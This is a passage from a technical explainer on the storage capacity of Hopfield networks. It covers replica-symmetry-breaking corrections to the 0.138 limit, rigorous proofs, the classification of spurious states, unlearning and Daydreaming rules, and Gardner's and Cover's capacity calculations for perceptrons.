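is negative whenever C is above zero. At the limit it gives −0.0014 for the retrieval state. In a network of 1000 units this would mean about a quarter of a state.

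The assumption of replica symmetry must therefore be wrong at zero temperature. The resulting error is probably smaller for retrieval states than for the spin-glass state, whose entropy of −0.07 is fifty times further from zero. For retrieval states at small load α, the assumption fails only below a temperature of roughly √(8α/9π) e^(−1/(2α)), which is about 0.001 at a load of 0.1. Nearly every unit has frozen by that temperature, so the assumption can introduce little error. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky expected the corrected limit to be slightly higher than 0.138.

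The correction, by the physicist Giorgio Parisi, sorts the replicas into groups. Two replicas in the same group agree more closely than two from different groups. A second step divides each group into subgroups, and the full theory has infinitely many steps. For a Hopfield network, this means that there is a cluster of low points near a pattern instead of a single one. These low points have the same number of errors, but in different places.

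Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, carried out the first two steps.

| Assumption | Capacity | Overlap at the limit | Entropy per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry | 0.137906 | 0.9674 | −0.00145 |
| One step of symmetry breaking | 0.138186 | 0.9668 | −0.00010 |
| Two steps | 0.138188 | 0.9668 | −0.00010 |

In a network of 1000 units, the whole correction amounts to about a third of a pattern. With one step of replica symmetry breaking, states in different groups have an overlap of 0.9965, so they differ in about 2 units out of 1000. The entropy is still negative, and Steffan and Kühn expect it to remain so after any finite number of steps. Under replica symmetry, the capacity is oddly highest at a small positive temperature, about 0.024, where it reaches 0.1382. By analogy with a better-understood spin glass, they conjecture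 that in the full theory the capacity stays at about that value down to zero temperature, which would make it the exact limit there.

### What simulations found

In 1986 Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund had calculated the one-step correction and reported a different capacity, 0.144. This seemed to settle a small discrepancy between the theory and simulations by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, which had given 0.145 ± 0.009. Steffan and Kühn started from the same free energy but could not reproduce 0.144. The earlier group had searched for the solution by random sampling, whereas Steffan and Kühn derived and solved the equations it must satisfy. A separate check with other software agreed with their result to nine digits. The 1986 value appears to have been wrong despite matching the simulations, so such a match should not be treated as confirmation.

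Steffan and Kühn regarded the difference between 0.138 and 0.145 as an open problem. It falls within the quoted uncertainty, but 0.138 is near the bottom of the range from 0.136 to 0.154. They proposed two explanations in case the difference is real. Small networks may get caught behind barriers that grow more slowly than N, which would make the usual extrapolation to infinite networks unreliable. Alternatively, the dynamics may freeze in states that an equilibrium theory does not capture. According to the 1985 paper, some states near a pattern may be stable against every single flip even above the limit, although at any positive temperature they would decay much faster than true retrieval states. A simulation at zero temperature would count them as successful recall. Steffan and Kühn add that newer simulations by Klaus-Robert Müller, with the usual extrapolation, agreed with their value.

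The theory is less accurate for a variant of the model in which only 10% of the units are active in each pattern. With a learning rule and threshold suited to such patterns, replica symmetry gives a capacity of 0.484 and one step of symmetry breaking gives 0.495. Simulations gave 0.585 ± 0.01, so even the higher prediction is about 15% too low, far outside the stated error. The theory's accuracy for patterns of fair coin flips therefore does not automatically extend to other kinds of pattern, even within the same family of models.

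It has worked better with one kind of correlation. In 2026 Stojnic studied networks that store several noisy copies of each pattern but never the pattern itself, and calculated when the network can recover the original. Simulations with about 1000 units closely matched the calculated capacity across the full range of noise levels. Stojnic used a different method, but it gives the same 0.138 for ordinary patterns.

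### What mathematicians have proved

Rigorous work began with small loads. Bovier and Gayrard review Michel Talagrand's proof that the replica-symmetric solution is correct for a range of small loads and temperatures, along with their own proof. For larger loads, mathematicians could not even show that the free energy settles to a definite value as N grows.

Three papers from October and November 2026, all produced with help from AI models, changed this. Barra and Durante proved that the limit exists at every load and temperature, without assuming replica symmetry, but found no explicit formula. Camilli and colleagues announced a formula for patterns with Gaussian entries, with detailed proofs to follow. It shows that replica symmetry fails throughout the spin-glass phase and that the 1985 free energy is strictly too low there. Ali, Boursier and colleagues then proved a formula for the original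 ±1 patterns in *Free energy of the Hopfield model* (2026).

If the binary patterns are all replaced with Gaussian ones, the network has no retrieval phase at any positive load. Camilli and colleagues point out that Gaussian patterns have no preferred directions, since rotating the whole set produces another set that is just as likely. At equilibrium, the network's overlap therefore spreads over all the patterns. Ali and colleagues proved that the free energy for ±1 patterns is nevertheless the same as when all but one of them are replaced with Gaussian patterns. This supports the 1985 picture of a single recalled pattern in a background of Gaussian noise.

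Ali and colleagues also proved that the ±1 and Gaussian free energies differ at low temperatures if the load is below (π − 2)²/(8π), or about 0.0519. They expect such a difference to mean that the network's typical state overlaps with a pattern. The two energies in the 1985 solution cross at exactly this load. Like Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, Ali and colleagues believe the true threshold is higher.

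These theorems do not establish the capacity of 0.138. The free energy depends on the lowest states, and between 0.05 and 0.138 the retrieval states are only metastable. The lowest state is a spin-glass state both just below and just above the capacity, so the free energy need not show any change at 0.138.

To prove results about the capacity itself, researchers have to examine the energy close to a pattern. In *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi considered all the states at a fixed distance from a stored pattern. They showed that up to a load of 0.113, with a probability that approaches 1 in large networks, even the lowest-energy state among them can reduce its energy by moving closer to the pattern, so a stable state must lie within that distance. This improved on the 0.08 that earlier proofs had reached using energy barriers. For small loads,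 their estimate of the distance from the pattern to the nearest stable state agrees with the error rate in the 1985 paper.

Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, came much closer to the replica value. Stojnic calculated the lowest energy at each distance and defined capacity as the largest load at which this energy has a dip near the pattern. The first level of the calculation gives

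α = max [(1 − 2δ)/(√2 x) − (2/√(2π)) e^(−x²)]², with erf(x) = 1 − 2δ,

where δ is the fraction of wrong units. Replacing x by y turns this into the single equation derived above, so the maximum is again 0.137906. The second level gives 0.138186, the same as one step of symmetry breaking. For Newman's criterion of an energy barrier, the two levels give 0.1295 and 0.1298.

Stojnic reached these numbers without replicas, but they rest on other assumptions. The method uses a duality theorem from a companion paper to replace the search over states with a set of equations. It treats the other stored patterns as Gaussian, on the grounds that this does not substantially change the result. No rule determines in advance how many levels are needed, so Stojnic solved the equations numerically at successive levels until the answer almost stopped changing. The definition of capacity also depends only on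 the shape of the energy. The network can settle in a dip near the pattern, but whether it gets there from a damaged copy depends on the starting state and the order of the updates.

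## Telling spurious states apart and finding what makes recall fail

A network that fails to recall a pattern still settles into a stable state, and that state's overlaps with the stored patterns show what kind it is. The simplest spurious state is a stored pattern with every sign reversed. It does little harm, since one can reserve a unit that is +1 in every pattern and reverse all the signs of any final state in which that unit is −1.

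The other kinds are mixture states, which resemble several patterns at once, and spin-glass states, which resemble none.

### The majority vote of three patterns

Given three random patterns, ξ, η and ζ, we can set each unit to the sign that at least two of them share. At any unit there are four equally likely cases: η and ζ both agree with ξ, only η disagrees, only ζ disagrees, or both disagree. The majority differs from ξ only in the last case, so it matches ξ at three quarters of the units, and its overlap with ξ is ¾ − ¼ = ½. Its overlaps with η and ζ are also ½.

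In a very large network with few patterns, the overlaps with all the other patterns are negligible. The input to unit i is then

hᵢ = ½(ξᵢ + ηᵢ + ζᵢ).

The sum in brackets is ±3 or ±1, so its sign is always the majority sign, and no unit flips. The input has strength 3/2 at the quarter of the units where all three patterns agree and 1/2 at the rest.

The argument fails for two patterns, because they cancel at half the units and nothing fixes the states of those units. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013), a study of a diluted version of the model, notes that mixtures of an even number of patterns are saddle points of the standard energy, so the network can always move from them to a state of lower energy. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, gives the overlap for equal-weight mixtures of any odd number n of patterns. It is 2^(1−n) times the number of ways to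 choose (n − 1)/2 items from n − 1, which is 3/8 for five patterns and 5/16 for seven.

The patterns in a mixture need not have equal weight. In one five-pattern mixture, two patterns decide the sign wherever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it elsewhere. This mixture has an overlap of ½ with each of the first two patterns and ¼ with each of the other three. Gayrard proved that mixtures like these are exactly stable as long as the number of stored patterns stays below a constant times N/ln N. The limit for exact recall of the stored patterns follows the same growth law. Gayrard also conjectured that no other stable states in that range have appreciable overlaps with the stored patterns.

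Cross-talk destroys mixtures much sooner than it destroys stored patterns. Three quarters of the units in a three-pattern mixture have a signal of ½ instead of 1, so they tolerate half the noise, which means a quarter of the load. That suggests a limit near 0.138/4, or 0.035. The zero-temperature replica equations give a more exact value. If y again stands for m/√(2αr), they become

m = ¼[erf(3y) + erf(y)],

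α = ½[m/y − (2/√π)(¾e^(−y²) + ¼e^(−9y²))]².

The load reaches its maximum, 0.0299, at y = 1.69. This maximum agrees with the figure of 0.03 in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*. The last column below gives the results of the same calculation for larger mixtures.

| Patterns in the mixture | Overlap with each | Energy per unit at very low load | Largest load at which it exists |
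|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a stored pattern) | 1 | −0.500 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −0.375 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 3/8 | −0.352 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 5/16 | −0.342 | 0.011 |

As the number of mixed patterns n grows, the energy of the mixture approaches −1/π (about −0.318), which is also the energy of the spin-glass state at vanishing load. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky concluded that mixtures of very many patterns merge into the spin-glass phase.

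### Sorting the end states of a simulation

Someone with a simulation and the list of stored patterns can sort the end states as follows.

1. Check that no single update would change any unit. A network that updates all its units at once may be alternating between two states instead of resting in one.
2. Compute the overlap with every stored pattern and rank the results by size, ignoring the sign. If the largest is above about 0.95, the network has recalled that pattern, or its reverse if the overlap is negative.
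3. Otherwise, take the three patterns with the largest overlaps, reverse any whose overlap is negative, and construct their majority vote. If the end state has an overlap above about 0.95 with this vote, it is a three-pattern mixture. Repeat with five and seven patterns, and with unequal weights if the overlaps are unequal.
4. If nothing fits, the state is probably a spin-glass state. To confirm this, repeat the simulation at the same load with more units. The overlaps of a spin-glass state shrink as 1/√N, while those of a mixture stay where they are.

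Step 3 uses the majority vote because overlaps alone can make a spin-glass state look like a mixture. In a network of 1000 units at a load of 0.03, the replica solution gives a spin-glass state a typical overlap of 0.18 with each of the 30 patterns. The largest of the 30 overlaps would be about 0.4, which is easy to mistake for the ½ of a mixture. With 10,000 units at the same load, the largest would be about 0.17.

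Biased or correlated patterns create two further complications. If 80% of the entries in every pattern are +1, the state with every unit at +1 has an overlap of 0.6 with each pattern but carries no information about any of them. Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi (2026), in *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns*, found exactly this overlap when they started a network from states nearly unrelated to its patterns. If the patterns fall into groups of similar items, the network may settle into a state that resembles a typical member of a group but was never stored. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) treats these "prototype states" as a separate class because they can be useful.

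### Do spurious states crowd out the memories?

The 1985 theory supports only part of a common explanation of the capacity limit, which is that spurious states multiply until recall fails. Caprioti and colleagues write that storing too many patterns can introduce unintended minima and that the network becomes overloaded as a result. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a landscape that grows more crowded until recall becomes unstable.

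The number of three-pattern mixtures at first grows with the number of stored patterns, p. Each of the three patterns can enter with either sign, so there are 8 × p(p − 1)(p − 2)/6 mixtures, which is 960 for 10 patterns, 9120 for 20 and 32,480 for 30. In a network of 1000 units, however, rising cross-talk removes all of these mixtures above 30 patterns, according to the large-network theory. Recall still works up to about 138 patterns, so mixtures cannot be what makes it fail.

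Spin-glass states do not mark the limit of recall either. They exist at every load, and recall does not get worse when they become the lowest-energy states at a load of 0.051.

The number of spin-glass states probably rises with load. *The number of metastable states in the generalized random orthogonal model* studies a close relative of the Hopfield model in which the stored patterns have exactly zero overlap with one another. It finds that the number of stable states is exponential in N at every load and increases with load. Orthogonality itself adds to these states, so the count does not carry over to Hopfield's network. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) mentions earlier work that found an exponential increase in spurious states beyond capacity.

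Recall collapses because the retrieval states vanish, not because of crowding by spurious states, however many there are. A simple test is to start the network exactly in a stored pattern. If there is a stable state a few flips away, the network should stay close to the pattern, regardless of how many other stable states lie elsewhere. It does so below a load of 0.138. Above that load, a large network drifts away because cross-talk has removed the retrieval state. Cross-talk has already removed the mixture states at lower loads, so the network ends in a spin-glass state, the only kind left.

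The same test can help diagnose why recall fails. If the network starts at an intact pattern and leaves it, the load is too high for the learning rule, and better starting copies will not help. If it stays at the intact pattern but fails to recall it from a damaged copy, the pattern's basin of attraction is too small for that amount of damage.

### How much damage a pattern can survive

Researchers measure basins of attraction by plotting a retrieval map. They start the network at a chosen overlap with a stored pattern, let it settle, record the final overlap, and average over many patterns and starting states. A basin appears as a plateau where the final overlap is close to 1. If the plateau begins at a starting overlap of 0.7, the network can typically repair random damage to 15% of the entries.

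There is no formula for where the plateau begins. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) points out that a full calculation would have to track the network's state over time, and that nobody has done this for the standard Hopfield model. Dehghani adds that the size of a basin depends on the update rule, the temperature, the correlations among the patterns and how one chooses the damaged copies. A figure for basin size therefore means little without those details.

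At low load, random damage to a stored pattern rarely leads the network into a mixture. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) explains that a mixture requires a sizeable overlap with several patterns at once, which a randomly damaged copy of one pattern almost never has in a large network. Mixtures may be more likely near the edge of the basin. *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* reports that in simulations, a related network started just outside the basin of a stored pattern typically ended in a mixture with one large overlap and two or more smaller ones, and hardly ever in another stored pattern.

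Starting the network from random states is a poor way to measure basin size. In a large network, nearly all states have an overlap close to zero with every pattern, so the patterns' basins can make up a negligible share of all states even when the network can recover each pattern from a heavily corrupted copy.

### Noise and unlearning

Noise is the simplest remedy for mixtures. With a small, fixed number of patterns in a large network, the 1985 paper finds that mixtures exist only below a temperature of 0.46, less than half the temperature at which recall fails. At a load of 0.02 a temperature of 0.14 is enough to remove the three-pattern mixtures. (*Prototype Analysis* attributes mixtures to a raised temperature, which is the wrong way round.)

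Noise lowers capacity and does not remove spin-glass states, which persist at any temperature where the network can recall a pattern. It can help against mixtures, but these exist only at loads below 0.03, so noise is useful only in lightly loaded networks.

In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed unlearning, a way to weaken spurious states directly. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) describes the procedure. The network starts from a random state and settles into a stable state σ. Hebb's rule then runs in reverse, subtracting a small amount, (ε/N)σᵢσⱼ, from each weight, and the process repeats. Researchers also call the method dreaming because it was inspired by a hypothesis that dreaming rids the brain of unwanted memories.

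One such step raises the energy of σ by about εN/2, and the energy of any other state by about εNq²/2, where q is its overlap with σ. If σ is a spin-glass state whose overlap with a stored pattern is 0.1, the pattern loses only 1% as much depth as σ. These small losses add up over many steps, and a step that happens to end in a stored pattern raises that pattern's energy by the full amount, about εN/2. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024) explains that too many steps eventually destroy every memory, so the user has to tune the number of steps.

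Takeuchi and colleagues calculated how much capacity a network gains from a variant that needs no repeated dreaming. The variant subtracts an approximation of the average correlations between units at high temperature. These correlations contain information about the spurious states but little about any one pattern. For one choice of settings, the replica method gives a capacity of about 0.272, almost twice the usual 0.138.

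Unlearning postpones the failure of recall to a higher load by reducing cross-talk, which also bears on the crowding account. Takeuchi and colleagues quote an earlier signal-to-noise estimate for this variant by K. Nokura. With their settings and a load of 0.272, the estimated signal is 0.67 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.26, a ratio of 2.6. Hebb's rule at the same load has a signal of 1 and noise of 0.52, a ratio of 1.9. At its own limit of 0.138, Hebb's rule has a ratio of 2.7, so both rules fail at about the same ratio of signal to noise.

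Simulations with 1000 to 5000 units followed the theory reasonably well wherever recall was good. They all started from intact patterns, so they test whether the patterns are stable but provide little evidence about the size of the basins. *Eigenvector dreaming* (Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues, 2023) describes the original procedure as a simple change in the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the weight matrix. Serricchio and colleagues report that a version based on this idea performs as well as the original by subtracting the largest eigenvector at each step.

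### Daydreaming

Serricchio and colleagues removed the need to stop at the right moment by combining learning and unlearning in every step. Their rule, Daydreaming, picks a stored pattern ξ at random, lets the network settle from a random start into a state σ, and changes each weight by

(ξᵢξⱼ − σᵢσⱼ)/(τN),

where τ sets the speed of learning. On average the weights stop changing once each pair of units agrees as often in the end states as it does in the stored patterns. Further steps then do no damage.

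In networks of 1000 units at a load of 0.4, where Hebb's rule fails completely, Daydreaming made the random patterns stable and recovered them from starting states with an overlap of about 0.7 or more. The patterns remained stable up to a load of 1, where their basins shrank to nothing. At a load of 0.1, where Hebb's rule already works, the basins grew only slightly. Daydreaming takes far more computation than Hebb's single pass. At a load of 0.4, training needed about 256 rounds of 1000 steps, and each step includes a complete recall run.

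The older pseudo-inverse rule also makes patterns stable up to a load of 1, by cancelling the cross-talk between them, but its basins are smaller. Doi and colleagues tested it in networks of 500 units at a load of 0.4. Recall needed a starting overlap of about 0.75 for random patterns, and about 0.9 when 80% of the entries were +1, so only about 5% of the starting entries could be wrong in that case. A version of Daydreaming that first subtracts the average pattern gave larger basins.

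Doi and colleagues trace the difference to the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. The pseudo-inverse rule makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal (before self-connections are removed), while Daydreaming leaves them spread over a broad range. When Doi and colleagues constructed matrices with intermediate spreads, broader spreads gave larger basins. This is evidence that two networks can store the same patterns equally stably and still differ in how much corruption of a pattern they can correct.

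In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings* (2025), D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues also obtained large basins, by training the weights so that each unit's state is as predictable as possible from the states of the others. For small training sets, they report larger basins than any classical Hopfield rule produces.

### When an unstored state is the right answer

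Real data often have shared parts. Images of faces contain eyes and mouths, and a state that combines familiar parts in a new way may be a good face. Negri, Lauditi and colleagues studied a simple version of this in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023). They generated D random lists of N signs, which they called features, and made each pattern by adding all the features with random weights and taking the sign of each entry. The network stored the patterns by Hebb's rule and was not given the features.

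With few patterns, the network stores them, though its capacity is below 0.138 because the patterns are correlated. With more patterns, it enters a spin-glass phase and recalls none of them. If the number of patterns keeps growing and D/N is below about 0.138, the features themselves become stable states.

This happens because each pattern has a small overlap with every feature, typically about 0.8/√D, or 0.1 with 60 features. Every stored pattern therefore reinforces all the features slightly, and the rest of its contribution averages out over many patterns. As the number of patterns grows, the weights become proportional to those Hebb's rule would produce if the features themselves were stored. The limit of 0.138 then applies to the number of features per neuron, D/N, and the number of stored patterns no longer matters. Simulations with D/N = 0.03 agreed very well with the predicted transition.

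Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, simulated networks storing examples that each combined only a few features, such as three, with random signs. A three-feature example is exactly the majority vote of its signed features, so it becomes a mixture state once the features behave like stored patterns. In networks of 32,000 units, the stored examples were stable at low load, became unstable as the load rose, and became stable again after the network had learned the features. Examples the network had never stored became stable at the same point.

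The mixture limits from the earlier table now apply to the features. With very many stored examples, three-feature combinations should be stable for D/N up to about 0.03, and five-feature ones up to 0.016. In a network of 32,000 units, 900 features would fall within the first limit and form nearly a billion three-feature combinations. Kalaj and colleagues' predicted transitions matched the simulations well. They call this unexpected, because the calculation assumed that each stored example combined all the features, while those in the simulations combined only a few. If the examples to be recalled also combine all the features, the number of features can grow only as √N.

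These results complicate any measurement of memorisation. A stored example may be stable because the network memorised it, or because the network would stabilise any combination of the same features. Distinguishing the two requires testing unseen examples from the same source. If these are equally stable, the stability of the stored examples is not evidence of memorisation. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* examines the corresponding question for diffusion models.

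Whether a mixture is an error also depends on what it mixes. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) distinguishes between mixtures of examples from different classes, which hinder recall, and mixtures of examples from the same class, which help the network generalise. Spin-glass states remain a problem in either case. Kalaj and colleagues note that a network that has learned the features still ends in a spin-glass state with high probability when it starts from a random state, so it can recognise a valid new example but cannot reliably produce one unprompted.

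Serricchio and colleagues observed a similar change with real images. They used Daydreaming to train a network of 196 units on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. It stored somewhere between 80 and 160 of them perfectly, a load of 0.4 to 0.8. As they added more, the training images became unstable, while unseen images moved closer to the stable states. With about 10,000 or more training images, the network settled into states that had an overlap of about 0.75 with the starting image, whether or not that image was in the training set. For the average image of each digit, the overlap was about 0.85. The network no longer stored individual images, but its stable states still resembled digits.

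## The limit for the best possible weights

Daydreaming and the pseudo-inverse rule keep random patterns stable up to a load of 1, about seven times the limit of 0.138. The lower limit is therefore specific to Hebb's rule, which sets the weights without testing recall. Training a modern network adjusts its weights until errors are rare, so the capacity of the best possible weights, however they are found, is a better measure of its limit than the capacity under Hebb's rule.

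In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner found a way to calculate this limit. She fixed the patterns and asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would make them stable, whereas Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky had fixed the weights and asked which states are stable. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* (Györgyi, 2018) explains that this reverses the analogy with magnets, so that the weights take the place of the spins and the patterns become constraints on the weights.

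### One unit at a time

Whether a pattern is stable depends on the sign of each unit's input, and the input to unit i depends only on the weights coming into that unit. If wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ may differ, the problem therefore splits into N separate problems, each about a single unit with about N inputs. Such a unit, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum, is a perceptron. Gardner required that for every pattern

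ξᵢ Σ wᵢⱼ ξⱼ / |wᵢ| ≥ κ,

where |wᵢ| is the length of the unit's list of weights and κ is the margin. Dividing by the length prevents the unit from meeting the requirement just by scaling up its weights. At κ = 0 the patterns are merely stable. The reason for asking for a positive margin, as *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) explains, is to give them basins of attraction as well.

Treating the units separately generally produces asymmetric weights, so the network has no energy function and may never settle when it starts away from a stored pattern.

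### The solutions shrink to a point

Since only the direction of the weights matters, all possible settings for one unit form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. At zero margin, each pattern rules out the half of the sphere that gives the wrong sign (Malatesta, 2023, *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*). The fraction V of the sphere that remains after applying all p patterns is the Gardner volume.

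Averaged over sets of patterns, V is 2⁻ᵖ, which never reaches zero. This average misleads for the same reason as the average of Z in the Hopfield calculation, so Gardner used replicas to average ln V instead. Each replica is now a set of weights that satisfies the same patterns. The order parameter q is the typical similarity of two solutions chosen at random: 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are the same. With load α = p/N, the result is

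(ln V)/N = ½ ln(1 − q) + q/(2(1 − q)) + α⟨ln H((κ + √q z)/√(1 − q))⟩,

where H(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and ⟨ ⟩ averages over a standard normal z. The correct q is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. (As Györgyi explains, letting the number of replicas go to zero turns a maximum into a minimum.) Solving for q at zero margin gives:

| Load | Similarity of two solutions, q |
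|---|---|
| 0.138 | 0.09 |
| 0.84 | 0.5 |
| 1.70 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 |

At the load where Hebb's rule fails, two randomly chosen solutions still have almost nothing in common, so a huge variety of weights would work. As the load grows, the solutions become more alike until they all point in the same direction.

To find where that happens, let q approach 1. For large positive x, ln H(x) is close to −x²/2, and the largest terms combine into

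(ln V)/N ≈ [1 − α⟨(κ − z)₊²⟩]/(2(1 − q)),

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. While the bracket is positive, the expression shoots up as q approaches 1, so its minimum lies at a smaller q and solutions exist. Once the bracket is negative, the expression falls without limit and the volume is zero. The capacity is therefore

α = 1/⟨(κ − z)₊²⟩ = 1/[(1 + κ²)H(−κ) + κe^(−κ²/2)/√(2π)].

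*Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) derives the same formula slightly differently. The denominator is the mean squared amount by which a random input falls short of the margin. At κ = 0, half the inputs fall short, and their squares contribute half the variance of a standard normal variable, or ½. The capacity is therefore 2, so the best weights can store 2N patterns.

The replica calculation needs no correction here because the solutions form a convex set, an intersection of half-spheres with no holes or separate pieces, and replica symmetry holds for such a set. Mathematicians have since proved the formula for every margin of zero or more.

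### Cover's count

The information theorist Thomas Cover had obtained the figure of 2 in 1965 without using physics. Each input pattern defines a hyperplane through the origin in the space of weights. These hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and all the weight vectors in one region give the same output signs for the p patterns. The number of regions, C(p, N), is therefore the number of sign assignments that a perceptron can produce for these inputs.

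Now add another pattern. Its cut splits every region it passes through. The cut is itself a space of N − 1 dimensions, and the older cuts divide it into C(p, N − 1) pieces, one for each region it splits. Hence

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and the solution is

C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1.

Dividing the number of assignments a perceptron can produce by the 2ᵖ possible assignments gives the chance that it can produce a random one. This equals the chance that p − 1 fair coin flips give at most N − 1 heads, which is exactly one half at p = 2N.

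With 10 inputs the transition is gradual. The chance is 91% for 15 patterns, 50% for 20 and 15% for 25. With 1000 inputs the transition is much sharper, and the chance falls from about 99.9999% at 1800 patterns to about 0.001% at 2200.

*Storage Capacity Evaluation of the Quantum Perceptron using the Replica Method* (2024) defines capacity as the largest p for which C(p, N)/2ᵖ equals 1, and gives it as 2N. Taken literally, the definition gives N, because the ratio is exactly 1 only up to p = N. Between N and 2N some assignments are impossible, although their share of the total approaches zero as the network grows. If every assignment must be storable, the limit is therefore p/N = 1.

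### Bits per weight

At zero margin, a perceptron with N weights can reproduce 2N random signs, which is 2 bits per weight. The comparison with Hebb's rule depends on how symmetric weights are counted. In Gardner's calculation, each unit has its own N weights, so the network has N². A Hebbian network's weight matrix also has N² entries, but it is symmetric, so only half of them are independent. At a load of 0.138, with 1.6% of the entries wrong, each recalled entry carries about 0.88 bits. The Hebbian network therefore stores 0.12 bits per weight if the two matching entries for each connection are counted separately, as in Gardner's calculation, and 0.24 bits if they are counted as one weight.

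This comparison makes Hebb's rule look better than it is, because only Gardner's limit rules out all errors. If every pattern must be recalled exactly, Hebb's rule can store only about 36 patterns in a network of 1000 units. Cover's count gives a better than 99% chance that some set of weights would keep 1800 random patterns exactly stable in the same network.

A real-valued weight can hold at most 2 bits, even though it can take infinitely many values, because most small changes to the weights cross none of the cuts and leave every output unchanged. Györgyi cautions that the weights of an associative memory take up about as much storage as a plain list of its patterns.

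A binary weight, which can only be +1 or −1, cannot hold more than 1 bit. N such weights have 2ᴺ possible settings, and each random pattern eliminates half of them on average, so beyond N patterns the expected number of settings left is below one. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated in 1989 that the true limit is lower, at about 0.833 patterns per weight, or 0.833 bits per weight.

Gardner's criterion fails for binary weights. Letting q approach 1 would give a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27 bits per weight, but a binary weight can store at most one bit. The solutions are now separate points, and they can all disappear before q approaches 1. Krauth and Mézard instead looked for the load at which the logarithm of the number of solutions reaches zero. Just below that load, two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights, according to Malatesta.

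Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist below the Krauth–Mézard value of about 0.833 with a probability that does not vanish, and later work raised this probability to nearly 1. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that none exist above it. Both proofs assumed that certain explicit functions are never positive, which ordinary numerical calculation supported but could not guarantee. One of these functions is defined on an infinite plane. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, changed coordinates to map the plane to a bounded region, then checked the region piece by piece using arithmetic with strict bounds on rounding errors. This computer-assisted proof establishes the assumptions behind both earlier results, which together give the Krauth–Mézard value as the limit, and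 places it between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work on Shmalo's proof.

### What a margin costs

Gardner's scale applies to both Hebb's rule and the pseudo-inverse rule. With Hebb's rule, a unit's input has a signal of 1 and noise of standard deviation √α, and the unit's weights have length √α. Dividing the input by this length gives margins with a mean of 1/√α and a standard deviation of 1. The unit flips for any pattern with a negative margin.

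The pseudo-inverse rule removes the spread. It requires the input to equal the correct entry exactly,

Σ wᵢⱼ ξⱼ = ξᵢ,

for every pattern. That is p equations for the N weights into each unit (here including its self-connection), and they have a solution for any set of linearly independent patterns. More than N patterns cannot be linearly independent, so the limit is a load of 1. Gardner's limit is twice as high because it only requires each input to have the correct sign. When one removes the self-connections, the input falls to 1 − α times the correct sign and the squared length of the weights to α(1 − α), so every pattern has a margin of √(1/α − 1).

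| Load | Hebb's rule, average margin | Hebb's rule, share below zero | Pseudo-inverse rule, margin | Best possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.138 | 2.69 | 0.4% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 8% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 21% | none | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 24% | none | 0 |

At low load, the pseudo-inverse rule is nearly optimal by this measure. Hebb's rule has a higher average margin even at a load of 0.138, but the few units with the lowest margins start the collapse.

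The margin also determines how much damage a unit can tolerate. Györgyi gives a formula for the first update, assuming that all units update at once and were trained independently. If 10% of the starting entries are wrong and the weights have the best possible margins, then after one update about 0.04% of the entries are wrong at a load of 0.138, 8% at 0.5, and more than 20% at 1. Thomas Kepler and Laurence Abbott found in simulations that such a network recovers the pattern only if the first update at least halves the number of errors. By that rule, 10% damage is too much at a load of 0.5, a quarter of the theoretical limit. For error correction, it therefore makes sense to choose the margin first and work out the capacity from it.

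### Sparse and correlated patterns

In a sparse pattern, only a small fraction f of the units is active. Most of the required outputs are then the same, and a suitable threshold gets most of them right before the weights store anything. If θ is the threshold, in units of the standard deviation of the input, the same reasoning as before gives

1/α = f⟨(θ − z)₊²⟩ + (1 − f)⟨(z − θ)₊²⟩,

with θ chosen to make the right-hand side as small as possible.

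| Active units | Capacity (patterns per weight) | Information (bits per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 19 | 1.6 |

For very small f, the capacity grows as 1/(2f ln(1/f)), and the information falls towards 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per weight. Sparse coding stores many more patterns but less information, because each pattern contains so little. Hebbian weights still fall well short of optimal ones. At 10% activity, the Hebb-type rule described earlier reached a load of only 0.585 in simulations, while the limit for optimal weights is 3.9.

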